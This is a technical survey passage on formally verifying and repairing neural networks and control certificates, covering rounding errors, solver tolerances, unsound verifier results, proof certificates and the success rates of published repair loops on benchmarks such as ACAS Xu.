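for some r slightly below λ. Both sides are 0 at the equilibrium, which is the case that dReal cannot decide. The solution is to divide out the factor that vanishes. By the mean value theorem, q(x) is at most ‖x‖ times the largest derivative of q between 0 and x. It is therefore enough to bound that derivative, and the new inequality has slack at the equilibrium.

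For example, let dx/dt = −x + x² and V = x². Then q(x) = x², λ is 2, and r can be 1.9. The original condition is 2x³ ≤ 1.9x², which becomes 0 ≤ 0 at the equilibrium. The derivative of q is 2x, so the new condition is 4|x| ≤ 1.9, which becomes 0 ≤ 1.9 at the equilibrium and holds for every |x| up to 0.475. Within that range, V falls at a rate of at least 0.1x², which proves convergence to 0.

*Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) extends this approach to systems whose leading term near the equilibrium has degree greater than 1, such as dx/dt = −x³. An analytic bound covers the inner neighbourhood, and a solver checks the remaining shell. Together they prove that every trajectory starting in the verified set converges to the equilibrium. The paper uses both dReal and alpha-beta-CROWN on its examples, so these proofs don't depend on one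 kind of verifier.

### ε-stability and ε-barriers

If the inner proof is unavailable, the user can instead specify ε-stability, a weaker property that a numerical solver can prove. Ordinary stability requires that, for every distance τ > 0, all trajectories starting close enough to the equilibrium stay within τ of it. ε-stability requires this only for τ ≥ ε. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) credits the definition to Sicun Gao and co-authors and shows how it fits into a general theory of stability.

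The proof uses two balls around the equilibrium, one of radius ε and a smaller one of radius ε′. An ε-Lyapunov function V must satisfy three conditions for some positive α, β and γ, with β < α:

- V is at least α outside the larger ball.
- V is at most β inside the smaller ball.
- V falls at a rate of at least γ outside the smaller ball.

A trajectory that starts in the smaller ball has V ≤ β when it leaves that ball. It could leave the larger ball only if V rose to α, but V decreases everywhere between the two balls. The trajectory may therefore leave the smaller ball, but it always returns and never leaves the larger one.

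For example, the system that settled at 0.05 is 0.1-stable, although its equilibrium is unstable. The proof uses V = x², ε = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.08. V is at least 0.01 outside the larger ball and at most 0.0064 inside the smaller one, and it falls at a rate of at least 0.00004 everywhere outside the smaller ball.

All three conditions have slack, so a δ-complete solver can confirm any valid ε-Lyapunov function if δ is small enough. The required δ can be extremely small, but solvers can also confirm the conditions for extremely small ε. On the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system, dReal confirmed them with ε = 10⁻¹² for a degree-six polynomial, which is much simpler than a typical neural network.

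Barrier functions allow a similar repair without weakening the final property. Let the safe set be B ≤ 0. An ε-barrier requires that the system start where B ≤ −ε and that B fall at a rate of at least some γ > 0 wherever B = −ε. For the safe set x ≤ 1 with B = x − 1 and ε = 0.01, the system must start at or below 0.99 and move inward at 0.99, so it never reaches 1. A small numerical error cannot turn this inward movement into an escape, as it could at the exact boundary. However, the proof no longer covers starting states between 0.99 and 1, or systems that only come to rest at the boundary.

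A second version allows temporary outward movement. For example, suppose every state that starts at or below 0.9 stays at or below 0.95 for the next T seconds and ends at or below 0.89. The same bounds then apply to the following T seconds, and so on, so the system never reaches 1, even though it may repeatedly leave the region x ≤ 0.9. Checking this takes more computation because it requires bounds on whole trajectories instead of a single rate.

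### How many certificates survive an exact check

Cao and colleagues warn that excluded neighbourhoods and numerical approximations "can change the proposition actually certified". To see how often this matters, they ran five earlier tools on the systems that each supports, 51 in total, with a limit of 40 minutes per system. They then checked the resulting certificates again under the exact conditions:

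| Tool | Systems tried | Proved under its own conditions | Proved under exact conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial search with the solver Z3 | 8 | 0 | – |
| FOSSIL 2.0 | 49 | 8 | 5 |
| Neural barrier functions with linear bounds | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Formulas found by reinforcement learning | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| SynNLF, polynomial networks | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| At least one of the five | 51 | 19 | 11 |

Eight of the 19 certificates were not confirmed, though they were not necessarily all wrong. For four of them, dReal returned "δ-sat", which neither confirms nor refutes the certificate. The other four, all from SynNLF, failed a stricter check of its algebraic conditions. The sample is also small, and losses varied greatly between tools, with the neural barrier method losing none of its four certificates.

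LLM2Cert's results show that a "δ-sat" result is weak evidence against a certificate. The tool proved 81 of 105 benchmark systems under the exact conditions, which involved 296 inequalities and other requirements. For eight of these, dReal returned "δ-sat", but Lean then proved the original statement without a tolerance or an excluded neighbourhood.

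## What do strict inequalities and rounding errors change?

Strict inequalities and rounding errors determine the verdict when the smallest value of g is 0 or very close to it, and repair tends to produce networks with this property. A mismatch of a millionth can make the loop return the same point forever or stop at a network that breaks the rule when it runs.

### When the smallest value is exactly 0

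In the θ − x example, the smallest repair is θ = 1, which makes g equal 0 at x = 1. If the rule is g ≥ 0, an exact verifier proves it and the loop ends. If the rule is g > 0, x = 1 is a genuine counterexample, but without a margin the hinge loss there is already 0, so the verifier can return x = 1 in every round. The strict rule also has no smallest repair, because for any θ above 1 there is a smaller θ that also satisfies it.

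*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines robustness as g ≥ 0, while *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) requires g > 0. For a classifier, g = 0 is a tie between two classes, and the predicted class depends on how the program breaks ties.

The specification files in the verification competition describe the violation instead of the rule, so it is easy to confuse strict and non-strict inequalities by accident. The rule g > 0 is written as the violation condition g ≤ 0, and the rule g ≥ 0 as the strict condition g < 0. Ladner and colleagues note that one 2026 entry, Agate, could not read strict inequalities.

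Rounding can also change the verdict. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so they round the result of each operation. Suppose a network computes g = (1 + x) − 1 in the common 32-bit format, which keeps about seven decimal digits. When x is −10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁹, 1 + x rounds to 1 and the computed value of g is 0. The rule g ≥ 0 then appears to hold at x = −10⁻⁹, where the true value is negative, and the rule g > 0 appears to fail at x = 10⁻⁹, where the true value is positive. Computing g as (1 − 1) + x gives the right verdict in both cases.

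### Solver tolerances

Some complete verifiers translate the network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and pass it to a general-purpose solver. The solver accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to a feasibility tolerance, commonly about 10⁻⁶.

The resulting error in g can be much larger. Suppose a ReLU's input lies between −1,000 and 1,000. The program gives the ReLU a variable a, which is 1 if it passes its input on and 0 if it outputs 0, and a constraint that limits its output to at most 1,000·a. If the solver accepts a = 10⁻⁶ as 0, the output can be 0.001 when it should be 0. If the next layer multiplies this by −10, g falls by 0.01. The solver may then report g = −0.005 at an input where running the network gives g = 0.005.

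The opposite error hides a violation. If the true minimum of g is −5 × 10⁻⁷ and the solver's error is 10⁻⁶, the solver may return 0, and the verifier then reports a proof. A false proof comes with no point to test, so it can't be caught the way a spurious counterexample can, by running the network at the reported point. Jia and Rinard allowed for an error of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the minimum computed by MIPVerify, a verifier that uses such a solver.

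### How large the training threshold must be

A small positive margin m stops the same point from returning if it exceeds the numerical errors of both training and verification. Let r be the most by which rounding changes g when the network runs during training, and let v be the largest error in the verifier's value of g. Training that reaches m at a stored point guarantees only that the true g there is at least m − r. A verifier that reports points with a computed value of 0 or less may report any point where the true g is at most v. It cannot return the stored point if

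m > r + v.

With r = 10⁻⁶ and v = 3 × 10⁻⁶, the margin of 10⁻⁴ that Boetius and colleagues use is 25 times the required amount. In the solver example above, v is 0.01, so the same margin is about 100 times too small.

The margin must also be large enough to change the stored parameters. In 32-bit floating point, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012. If the θ − x loop uses m = 10⁻⁸, the new parameter rounds back to 1 and the strict rule fails at x = 1 again. The gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers grow with the size of the numbers and are about 0.00006 near 1,000. After a few operations, the difference between two scores of that size can be wrong by more than 10⁻⁴, so a suitable m depends on the size of the scores.

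### How the competition checks counterexamples

The 2026 competition changed its check because the old one could alter the rule being tested. Earlier editions let a counterexample miss the specification's constraints by a small tolerance. Suppose x may lie between 0 and 1 and g = 1.00005 − x. The rule holds because the smallest value of g is 0.00005. But with an input tolerance of 10⁻⁴, x = 1.0001 is also permitted, and there g is −0.00005. One tool could prove the rule, another could submit this point as a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct.

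Under the new rules, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers ignore any output that the tool submits and compute their own on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs neural networks. The tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for borderline points applies only to this output. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one.

Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a point extremely close to the boundary may count as a violation on one computer and not on another. Always using the same software makes the result reproducible, but the result still depends on that software.

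A repair loop can use this check to train on clear violations and to keep points that clearly satisfy the rule only for refining the verifier's bounds. If the rule has a single output constraint, the borderline points have g between 0 and 10⁻⁴, so with a training margin above 10⁻⁴ they all still need correction.

### When the verifier proves a false rule

A false proof is worse than a stall because it makes the loop stop and report success. It can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a violation. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every problem in a vision-transformer benchmark where no entrant had found a violation. The organisers later found that these results were unsound.

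Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built problems with known violations to expose such errors. They trained small networks to misclassify chosen points near the edge of the permitted region, and also trained them to classify correctly every point that a gradient attack found. They kept only the violations that stronger attacks missed, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. The table shows how often each verifier "proved" one of these false properties, on the kinds of network where any errors occurred:

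| Verifier | Average-pooling networks | Tanh networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting on ReLUs | 10 of 20 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 20 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 of 20 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on ReLUs | 10 of 20 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 of 20 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 of 20 | 10 of 18 | 19 of 20 |
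| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 20 | 0 of 18 | Not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 of 20 | 0 of 18 | Not supported |

The average-pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, a library that alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use. An average-pooling layer replaces each small block of values with its average, and the library wrongly assumed that neighbouring blocks never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have fixed the bug. Because such bugs can affect every verifier that uses the same library, a second verifier adds little assurance if it shares code with the first. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how it works with an external solver, but the cause remains unknown.

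A repair loop may produce similar problems by itself. It too trains on the violations that an attack finds, so any that remain are the ones that attacks tend to miss. In the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured the distance, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point.

### Verifying the code itself

Most neural network verifiers reason about exact real numbers, so their answers can be wrong for the floating-point program that runs. In exact arithmetic, the function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. But Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. This drop of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ means the program violates monotonicity even though the mathematical function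 satisfies it.

General software verifiers can take rounding into account because they analyse the code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that range from single functions to whole networks. They gave each tool 900 seconds of processor time per program:

| Verifier | Correct | False alarm | False proof | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
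| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |

The other three made no errors but solved at most 37 programs each. In a repair loop, running the program on the reported input would expose a false alarm, but any of PeSCo's ten false proofs would end the loop.

ESBMC's clean record is recent. A bug caused many false proofs in its 2022 and 2023 versions, and nobody noticed it until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. ESBMC also scales poorly. It solved 16 of 108 problems on small networks with two hidden layers, and ten of those 16 involved networks with only four neurons per layer.

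Rounding can also remove a violation. When Manino and colleagues translated competition problems into C, they dropped two of the 208 unsafe ones because none of the known counterexamples still violated the property.

### Proved in theory, violated in use

Jia and Rinard searched for inputs on which a network violates a property that MIPVerify has proved. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove that no permitted change would alter its classification. They then took a permitted variant of the image with almost the smallest margin and repeatedly made tiny random changes to it, running the network each time. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets, using five ways of computing the network in PyTorch.

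In 82 of the 320 cases, a permitted image was found that the network misclassified despite the proof. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate, accounted for 32 of those 82 cases.

These images were designed to have almost no slack, so 82 in 320 does not indicate how often ordinary proofs fail. But a repair that minimises change also leaves almost no slack, even without an attacker. CROWN, a looser verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original handwritten-digit images and none of the darkened ones. Its looseness gave it a safety margin here, although Jia and Rinard could still fool it with a specially built network.

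Szász and colleagues show how far a deliberately designed network's behavior can differ from what was proved about it. They add a neuron that sums 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it. In 64-bit arithmetic, this order gives the exact answer, 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³ instead, every 1 it adds is lost to rounding, and the result is 0. This difference can switch on a hidden part of the network that changes the classification.

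All ten verifier configurations tested missed this backdoor and another triggered by the precision of the arithmetic. None of the eight computing environments tested triggered the 512-ones version, but some triggered easier versions. One network with an easier version classified 98.11% of images correctly on a GPU in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. Nothing in a repair loop encourages such a neuron to form, so this danger mainly concerns networks from untrusted sources.

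### Outward rounding and its limits

Outward rounding protects a proof from the verifier's own rounding errors. After each operation, the verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the exact value stays between them. With three digits, 1/3 becomes the range from 0.333 to 0.334. This loosens the bounds slightly, so a network for which the minimum of g is exactly 0 may fail the check even though it satisfies g ≥ 0.

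These bounds also cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations, but may not otherwise. For the neuron with 512 ones, outward rounding in the written order gives exactly 512 and misses 0, which a different order can produce. Matching the order is difficult because it can depend on the hardware, the library and the batch size.

Another option is to bound the rounding error in a way that holds for every order of operations. If rounding can change g by at most r, a proof of g ≥ r in exact arithmetic ensures that the computed value is at least 0. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about n·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. With 50 products whose absolute values add up to 10, this is about 3·10⁻⁵. Later layers can enlarge the error, so r for a whole network may exceed a slack of 10⁻⁴. Jia and Rinard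 warn that a guessed threshold guarantees nothing, and even a proved one may no longer hold after a switch to the Winograd algorithm or lower-precision hardware.

Restricting the values a network can use can remove rounding error completely. If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights multiples of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the error in the computed sum is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. This restriction makes the network coarser, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training much less for such networks.

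### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a simpler program can check. In the θ − x example with θ = 1, a violation of g ≥ 0 requires 1 − x < 0, while the input set requires x ≤ 1. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 < 1, which is impossible, so no violation exists. Under the strict rule g > 0, a violation requires only 1 − x ≤ 0, and the sum becomes 1 ≤ 1, which does not rule out a violation.

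*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) applies this idea to whole networks. The certificate is a tree of cases, and the checker combines linear constraints at each leaf to confirm the contradiction. If numerical error caused the verifier to produce a false proof, the check fails at a leaf and the user gets a warning.

The checker must itself be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents an alternative written in Imandra, a programming language and prover that can prove properties of the checker's code.

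Certificates can be very large and slow to check precisely, so *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) offers several checking modes that trade reliability against scale. Even a checked certificate covers only the network it describes, so a proof in exact arithmetic still needs a bound on the deployed program's rounding error. The competition currently requires evidence only for violations, but Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

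## How often do published loops finish?

Published loops finish on most of the problems their developers choose. Success rates range from 0 to 100%, and the choice of problems explains much of this range. For the ACAS Xu rule φ₂, a method from 2020 repaired none of the networks within three hours, while one from 2025 repaired all of them within seconds. Cao and colleagues found in 2026 that the loop FOSSIL 2.0 proved only 8 of a broad set of 49 control systems.

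### Six years of repairing ACAS Xu

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, ran a loop with no limit on time or rounds. Its removal step looks for the smallest change to one layer's weights that corrects every stored counterexample. An ordinary verifier can solve this step because the inputs are fixed and only the weight changes are unknown. A binary search then finds the smallest change.

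Goldberger and colleagues tried the loop on one ACAS Xu network that gave strong turn advice where a rule allowed only a weak turn or none. The first two repairs each changed a single weight in the last layer, and the third changed two. After several days, the verifier was still checking the third repaired network, and the researchers stopped it. The loop stalled while verifying a repair rather than while removing a counterexample, so the third network may have been correct. The counterexamples lay fairly far apart, which the researchers took as a sign that the violation was not minor.

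*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) presents a follow-up tool that avoids this problem by correcting a fixed list of inputs instead of trying to prove a rule. The tool can change several layers. In the paper's small example, changing two layers reduces the total weight change from 2.21 to 2.11. The search always runs until its time limit and returns the smallest change it has found, so reaching the limit is not a failure. However, the tool does not guarantee the network's behaviour on inputs outside the list.

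Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, divide the input region instead. Their tool, nRepair, checks the rule with the incomplete verifier DeepPoly and halves any region where the proof fails. When it cannot divide a region further, it finds a counterexample there and replaces the output of the neuron that contributes most to the violation with a fixed value. Once the counterexample is gone, it checks the region again. It adjusts at most 15 neurons in an ACAS Xu network, each at most 50 times. nRepair produces a set of modified copies of the network and a switch that selects a copy according to the input.

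Dong and colleagues report a success rate of 98.46% on 36 repair tasks, each limited to one hour. This figure is the average share of regions repaired per network. The tool fully repaired 32 of the 36 networks (89%), leaving six regions unrepaired in the other four. It can fail by using up its allowance of neurons, by running out of neurons it may still adjust, or by reaching the time limit, and the results do not separate these causes. Repairs took about six minutes on average, and verification accounted for 99.98% of the time.

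*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods with a three-hour limit. Its own tool first searches for violations with a global optimiser, then continues training the network with a penalty at the points found. It calls the verifier ERAN only when the optimiser finds no more violations. Of the 36 ACAS Xu tasks, 33 concerned φ₂. The other three covered φ₇, φ₈ and a combination of five rules, each on one network.

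| Method | Figures from | Rules | Time limit | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weight change | Goldberger and colleagues | One rule | None | 0 of 1 |
| Smallest weight change | Bauer-Marquart and colleagues | φ₂ and others | 3 hours | 0 of 35 |
| nRepair | Dong and colleagues | φ₂, φ₇, φ₈ | 1 hour | 32 of 36 |
| nRepair | Bauer-Marquart and colleagues | φ₂ and others | 3 hours | 29 of 36 |
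| SpecRepair | Bauer-Marquart and colleagues | φ₂ and others | 3 hours | 28 of 36 |
| SpecRepair with an early-exit verifier | Boetius and colleagues, 2023 | φ₂ | 3 hours | 34 of 34 |
| ProRepair | Ma and colleagues, 2025 | φ₂ | At most 21 seconds used | 36 of 36 |

All 28 of SpecRepair's successes and all 29 of nRepair's in the same test were on φ₂, a rule about a distant and slow intruder. Neither tool repaired φ₇, φ₈ or the combination. The two perfect results in the last rows also cover only φ₂, so the progress since 2020 has been on that one rule. Those results don't show how often a current loop could repair a network that must satisfy five rules at once.

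SpecRepair's eight failures were six timeouts and two "unknown" answers. The "unknown" answers came from a time limit inside ERAN. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues kept the default limit, though they write that a higher one would avoid these answers. They don't say whether the six timeouts occurred in the search for violations, in training or in verification.

In its two tests, nRepair never failed on the same network twice for φ₂. In the later test, it repaired three networks that it had failed to repair in its developers' test, but timed out on four others that it had repaired completely. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a network is hard to repair, since the settings or the computer may have caused the failure.

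SpecRepair also changed the networks much less than nRepair did. Its repaired networks agreed with the originals on a median of 99.5% of sampled inputs, compared with 87.6% for nRepair. But nRepair was much faster, taking a median of 10 seconds instead of 573. Dong and colleagues had measured 97.51% agreement for nRepair. They sampled only inputs in the rule's own region where the original network already obeyed the rule, so their figure measures how well the repair preserved correct behaviour there.

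### Image classifiers reverse the ranking

In their own tests, Dong and colleagues repaired 533 of 551 robustness cases, each of which involved a single image. The success rate was at least 95% for most networks, but only 84% for the largest handwritten-digit network.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested 100 cases on each of two datasets. They included DL2, a method that adds logical rules to the training loss but does not verify the result, so they checked its final networks with ERAN:

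| Method | Handwritten digits: repaired | Median accuracy | CIFAR-10: repaired | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 100 of 100 | 96.0% | 88 of 100 | 69.6% |
| nRepair | 84 of 100 | 97.3% | Not supported | – |
| DL2 | 10 of 100 | 91.9% | 100 of 100 | 61.8% |

A method's success rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rate on another. DL2 repaired only 3 of the 36 ACAS Xu cases and had the lowest success rate on digits, but it had the highest on CIFAR-10. SpecRepair's 12 failures on CIFAR-10 were six timeouts, one "unknown" answer and five cases listed only as failed.

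Success was easier in these tests because the digit network had already gone through certified training and the original CIFAR-10 network was only 58.6% accurate. Both methods raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy while repairing it, which they could not do for a network already trained to its best accuracy.

Repairing one image at a time is also easier than repairing several together. With ten images per case, SpecRepair succeeded in 10 of 10 cases and nRepair in none. With 25 images per case, SpecRepair succeeded in 3 of 4 cases. nRepair's changes are meant to apply only near the chosen image. When Dong and colleagues applied them everywhere, the largest digit network kept about two thirds of its original accuracy.

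### Five networks for computer systems

Ouroboros is a loop for small networks that replace parts of databases and operating systems. Wei, Jia and colleagues, in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, tested it on five tasks with the verifier Neurify. Each network has one or two hidden layers, with between 50 and 1,000 neurons per layer. They compared it with a plain loop that adds the counterexamples to the training data, and gave both 600 seconds:

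| Network's task | Rule | Plain loop | Ouroboros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a database key | Position off by at most 1,000 | 47 s | 47 s |
| Predict how long a program needs a piece of memory | Off by at most one of the lifetime classes | 175 s | 25 s |
| Estimate the size of a query's result | Monotone in two columns | 114 s | 43 s |
| Predict storage delays | Monotone in the length of the queue | 90 s | 47 s |
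| Recognise members of a set (Bloom filter) | At most 2.5% false positives | Timed out | 474 s |

Ouroboros finished all five tasks, and the plain loop finished four. The average speed-up of 2.8 is a slight underestimate because it counts the plain loop's timed-out run as finishing at the 600-second limit.

The first task hardly tests the loop, because its largest network satisfied the rule after the first round of training. A separate experiment suggests that the network's design mattered. The loop took four hours with one larger network for 145,000 keys, but 47 seconds with the version in the table, which has 120,000 keys and uses a first network to pass each key to a smaller second one.

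How often a loop succeeds also depends on the rule's tolerance. In the database tests by Boetius and colleagues, Ouroboros succeeded more than twice as often with a limit of 150 positions as with 100, so a developer who is free to choose a limit of 1,000 can make success much more likely.

Wei and colleagues say they chose tasks to cover different areas of computing and different kinds of rule, and preferred tasks that earlier verification work had not studied. They also simplified some networks because Ouroboros handles only basic architectures. They don't report dropping any task because it failed.

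### Monotonicity and security rules

Some projects obtain a guarantee even though the loop doesn't finish. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) trained small networks, with 12 or 16 neurons per layer, to predict quantities such as house prices and fuel consumption. For each training example, a solver looked for the worst violation of monotonicity involving that example. The loop added these violations to the data and repeated the process for 40 rounds of training.

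They measured success by the number of test examples that were still part of some violation. Across 11 combinations of dataset and features, that number fell by 62% on average, with reductions ranging from 21% to 100%. None of the 11 finished with a proof, which is the standard used for the other loops. Even in the one case with a 100% reduction, a pair of inputs outside the dataset could still violate the rule.

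The guarantee comes from a correction at prediction time, which Sivaraman and colleagues call an envelope. Suppose a house's predicted price should rise with its number of rooms, but the network predicts 300 for three rooms and 280 for four. The upper envelope gives every house the highest price that the network predicts for an otherwise identical house with the same number of rooms or fewer, so the four-room house also gets 300. The corrected predictions are monotone whatever the network predicts. Each prediction requires a solver call, which takes up to a few seconds. Searching the whole input space for a violation, as a normal verifier would, took about 48 minutes for one feature.

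*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) did complete the loop, but with lists of if-then rules instead of neural networks. These classifiers detect spam and websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency. Every rule whose conditions hold adds a fixed number to a score, and a complete integer-programming solver can check a property for all inputs. The properties include monotonicity and limits on how far the score can fall when an attacker changes a feature that is cheap to alter, such as the length of a profile description.

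All 15 of Chen and colleagues' models passed. The median training time was 25 minutes for the smallest dataset, 29 hours for the next and three days for the largest, compared with one minute for ordinary training. They give no time limit, so the 15 successes don't show how many would have finished within three hours, the limit in the SpecRepair tests. For the spam-account model that had to satisfy five properties at once, they used 6 rounds of model growth instead of 10, without explaining why. This model detected 81.6% of spam accounts, compared with 87.0% for an unrestricted one.

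### The same control loop at 95% and 16%

Two 2026 comparisons of loops that learn control certificates reported very different success rates for the same family of tools. FOSSIL succeeded in 124 of 130 runs (95%) in tests by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, but FOSSIL 2.0 proved only 16% of the systems in tests by Cao and colleagues.

Counting runs instead of systems makes little difference, because FOSSIL succeeded at least once on every benchmark in the first comparison. A more likely explanation is that those benchmarks covered only barrier certificates, while the second comparison used a much wider range of systems and certificates. The versions and settings may also have mattered. For a new control system, 16% is the more cautious estimate.

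Preciado's experiments show a similar spread within a single project, from 0 to 20 proofs in 20 runs, depending on the grid and the training margin. A success rate in this field therefore applies only to a specific combination of tool, problem and settings.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Adding more informative counterexamples has the clearest support. Ouroboros collects several per verification and samples more points around them, so that the training data shows where acceptable behaviour ends. In Wei and colleagues' tests, this alone cut the time for the memory task from 175 to 14 seconds and for the query task from 114 to 41 seconds. It also let the loop finish with a proof for the Bloom filter after 521 seconds, where it had previously timed out. Preciado's loop likewise adds perturbed copies of each point, but he did not test the loop without them.

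The evidence for running a quick search before verification is mostly about speed, and avoiding a call to the verifier helps most when that call is slow. Boetius and colleagues found that a falsifier often saved time on digit images but rarely found counterexamples on ACAS Xu. Ouroboros uses a simpler check, testing each new network on the counterexamples from earlier rounds and retraining it if it fails. This reduced the Bloom filter's time from 521 to 474 seconds but raised the memory task's from 14 to 25 seconds.

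Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also report that training on the worst violations led to more successful repairs than stopping at the first one found, but they give no figures. Boetius and colleagues found the opposite in later experiments on ACAS Xu. The earlier loop, from 2021, used an optimiser instead of a verifier to find violations, which may explain the difference.

SpecRepair doubles the penalty weight of every violation that remains after a round of training. In the θ − x example with the loss |θ| + 0.5·ReLU(0.01 − (θ − 1)), θ stayed at 0 because the penalty was too weak. One doubling raises the weight to 1, where moving θ towards 1.01 doesn't change the loss. A second raises it to 2, and θ moves to 1.01. Doubling can't help if the violation has no gradient. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues did not compare doubling with a fixed weight.

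None of these projects tested restarts as a separate remedy, but their repeated runs suggest how much restarts might help. On a six-dimensional system, FOSSIL succeeded in 70% of runs. If each attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Restarting helps only when failure depends on the random starting point, so it would probably not have helped Preciado's loop where all 20 runs diverged.

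Limiting the number of rounds keeps a loop from wasting time, though it doesn't help the loop find a proof. Successful loops tend to need few rounds. Ouroboros needed two for the query task, the successful runs of Hsieh and colleagues proposed at most seven candidates, and FOSSIL averaged 17 rounds on its hardest barrier benchmark. These numbers are low partly because of the limits, since a run that would have needed 100 rounds often counts as a timeout. Even so, after a few dozen rounds, changing the verifier or the training method is probably a better use of time than continuing.

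### Impossible rules that look like stalls

A loop also fails if no network of the given kind can satisfy the rule, and most published results don't distinguish this from a stall. SpecRepair's training step repeats until the network satisfies the rule at every stored counterexample. If the stored constraints contradict each other, SpecRepair keeps doubling the penalties until it times out.

Of the cases here, only the database experiment by Boetius and colleagues distinguishes models that can't be repaired from those SpecRepair failed to repair, because a direct solver showed which were repairable. At the limit of 100 positions, SpecRepair succeeded on 58% of all the models and about 81% of the repairable ones.

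The five φ₂ cases that SpecRepair left unfinished did have a solution. Setting the weights in an ACAS Xu network's last layer to 0 makes its outputs constant, and such a network, though useless, obeys the rule if its score for "clear of conflict" is lower than the others. The difficulty was in finding a solution or proving that it obeyed the rule, perhaps while keeping the network accurate.

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues returns "Failure" if it finds constraints that are impossible to meet. The constraints for their five properties can always be met, because if every if-then rule adds 0 to the score, the score never changes and all the constraints hold. The check would matter for a property that requires certain outputs to differ. With these five, a requirement that is too strict lowers accuracy instead, as it did for the spam-account model.

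### What a failed run should record

The cause of a failed run would be much clearer if we knew whether training had satisfied the stored constraints when the run ended and what the verifier last returned.

| Stored constraints | Verifier's last result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | "Unknown" or timeout | The verifier can't settle this network; more effort or a tighter method may help |
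| Satisfied | A new genuine counterexample | The loop is still making progress, perhaps too slowly |
| Satisfied | A spurious counterexample | The verifier's bounds are too loose |
| Not satisfied | Any | Training is stuck, or no network can satisfy the constraints |

The several-day run by Goldberger and colleagues belongs in the first row, because they state that the verifier was still working on a network that satisfied all the stored points. Readers can also diagnose Preciado's results, because he reports when the training loss was zero and when the Lipschitz constant grew. The 12 timeouts that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report on ACAS Xu and CIFAR-10 could belong in any row, so a developer cannot tell from them whether to change the verifier, the training or the rule.
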